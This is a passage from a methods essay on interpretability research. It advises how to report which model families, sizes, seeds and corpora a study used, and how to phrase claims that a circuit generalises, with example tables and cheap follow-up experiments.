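The same method works for a simple average. Suppose an effect measures 0.60, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05 in four families. The average is 0.20, but without the first family it falls to 0.07, so most of the effect comes from one family. Some claims can't be tested this way. Removing either family from Venkatesh's study leaves only one type of attention, so there is nothing to compare. Leaving out families also can't reveal a cause that all of them share, such as common web text.

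### A minimum report

None of these papers fully lists what to report about the choice of models, so the list below is a synthesis of the evidence so far, not an established standard. The right-hand column gives example entries for an imaginary study that looked for one circuit in six models.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Models, with exact versions | Pythia-160M, 1.4B and 6.9B; Qwen2.5-0.5B, 1.5B and 7B, all pretrained versions |
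| Number of families | two |
| Known lineages | Pythia: developer trained each size from scratch; Qwen2.5: what the developer states, or "not disclosed" |
| Corpora | the Pile; Qwen2.5's own corpus |
| Architectures | transformers with multi-head attention (Pythia) and grouped-query attention (Qwen2.5) |
| Seeds | one pretraining run per size |
| Results | a separate row for each model, including failures and models the researchers dropped |
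| Rival explanations tested | larger siblings: a quirk of one run, or an effect only in small models; second family: a quirk of one family's corpus, tokenizer, recipe or attention |
| Scope | one sentence that covers these models and no others |

Researchers can write most of this down in a few minutes if they do it while they still have the information. Srivastava had to infer the exact versions of some models after the experiments because the original records didn't include them. Tools also change, so Karne published copies of the feature labels taken from Neuronpedia, a website that can replace its labels at any time.

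The entry for seeds should state what the seed changed. Srivastava repeated the main experiment with five new seeds, but each run started from the same pretrained GPT-2. The new runs show that the result doesn't depend on one fine-tuning run, but they don't show that it would appear in another pretrained network. Srivastava describes this limit well, noting that the new runs stay "within the already selected model, corpus and temperature grid".

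A paper should list failures separately because they are easy to misread and an average would hide them. In most of Srivastava's settings, training a model on text sampled only from its most likely words made its word use more concentrated. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct was an exception, which could have been mistaken for a difference between model families. The cause was a repetition penalty, which discouraged the model from repeating words. It was part of the developer's default settings for that model, and Srivastava's code had picked it up. When Srivastava removed the penalty, the exception disappeared.

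### Rewriting "generalises across six models"

If the imaginary study found its circuit in every model, the abstract could read:

"We found the circuit in three sizes each of Pythia and Qwen2.5."

This is hardly longer than "the circuit generalises across six models", and it tells the reader much more. The methods or results section can add the rest:

"We tested one pretraining run per size. The circuit occurs in both families, which differ in corpus, tokenizer, training recipe and type of attention, so it does not require either family's version of these. We have not tested other families."

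If the circuit was missing from one model, the abstract should name that model: "We found the circuit in three sizes of Qwen2.5 and in the two larger sizes of Pythia, but not in Pythia-160M." Writing only "five of six models" would hide that the exception was the smallest Pythia tested.

"Generalises" is a risky word here because it suggests a prediction about models that nobody tested. By the earlier calculation for six families, the exception rate could still be as high as 39% at the 95% level after six successes out of six. If we count two families instead of six models, the limit rises to 78%. Neither figure is exact, since the families aren't random draws, but the choice of unit clearly makes a large difference.

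"Across scales and architectures" would also claim too much, because the study never varied the type of attention on its own.

### Practical objections

Testing more models sometimes takes too much compute, but the amount depends heavily on the method and the size of the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that it can take thousands of GPU-hours to train cross-layer transcoders, a relative of sparse autoencoders, for one 9-billion-parameter model. Circuit discovery can also be impractical for frontier models. Srivastava's study with new seeds, however, took 22 hours on Apple laptops, including the control runs.

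Running a 7-billion-parameter model costs roughly as much as running four or five 1.5-billion-parameter models. If researchers with a fixed budget want to make a claim about transformers in general, they would usually do better to drop the largest model in the family and test small models from several other families. This would be a poor choice for a claim about the effect of size.

Many model families have open weights, but far fewer come with a public training corpus or several seeds. This limits what researchers can learn about the causes of a result, but it doesn't justify counting sizes as separate families. A paper on one family can still be valuable if the reader is told that it covers only one.

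Probably the most serious objection for interpretability is that **the tools support only a few models**. Karne's method needed trained autoencoders and labels for their features, and Neuronpedia had labels for only four layers of the largest Gemma. A researcher who changes families may have to change autoencoders too, so a difference in results could come from either change.

Karne partly dealt with this by varying the autoencoders while keeping the model the same. The overlap pattern in the largest Gemma stayed much the same with 16 times as many features, and when more features were active at once. This check would have made a different result in Llama easier to interpret. Researchers can also use a simpler method on the second family. Attention scores and ablation don't require training a new tool, and probes, which are small classifiers that read one property from a model's activations,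 take little compute to train. A probe usually gives less detail than circuit discovery, but it may be enough to check whether a finding is worth pursuing.

Better tools won't remove every obstacle. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that researchers developed most of these methods for transformers that predict one token at a time. A diffusion language model fills in many positions at once, so there may be no single next token to measure. In a mixture-of-experts model, changing an activation in one layer can change which experts the later layers use, so the direct effect of the change is hard to separate from the effect of using different experts. The survey also notes that interpretability researchers lack widely accepted evaluation standards. This makes it hard to combine separate papers on different families, even when each paper is sound.

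Some reviewers may prefer "six models" to "two families" because a bigger number looks like more work. The minimum report includes both numbers, so authors don't have to hide the number of models to state the number of families. Reviewers could help by asking what each additional model was supposed to rule out, since a model added without a good reason uses computing time without making the paper stronger.

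### The cheapest useful addition

When there is time for only one more experiment, the best choice depends on the claim.

| Claim | Cheap addition that helps most |
|---|---|
| Some model does X | a second method, or a better control, on the same model |
| This family does X | the smallest size not yet tested |
| X changes with size | more seeds of the small sizes, where the developer has released them |
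| Transformers in general do X | one model from a family with a different corpus, at a size already tested |
| A type of attention causes X | a second family with a type of attention already in the study |
| The training text causes X | a model of the same design trained on different text |

The new model used to test the claim about transformers in general should be the same size as one already tested, so that a difference in size can't explain a failure.

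A second family with the same type of attention supplies the baseline that Venkatesh's study lacks, though it won't prove that attention is the cause.

The last row is the hardest to fill. Pythia's deduplicated versions are free to download, but their training text differs only slightly from that of the original models. For a larger change, a researcher may have to train a small model, which is still much cheaper than adding another 70-billion-parameter model.
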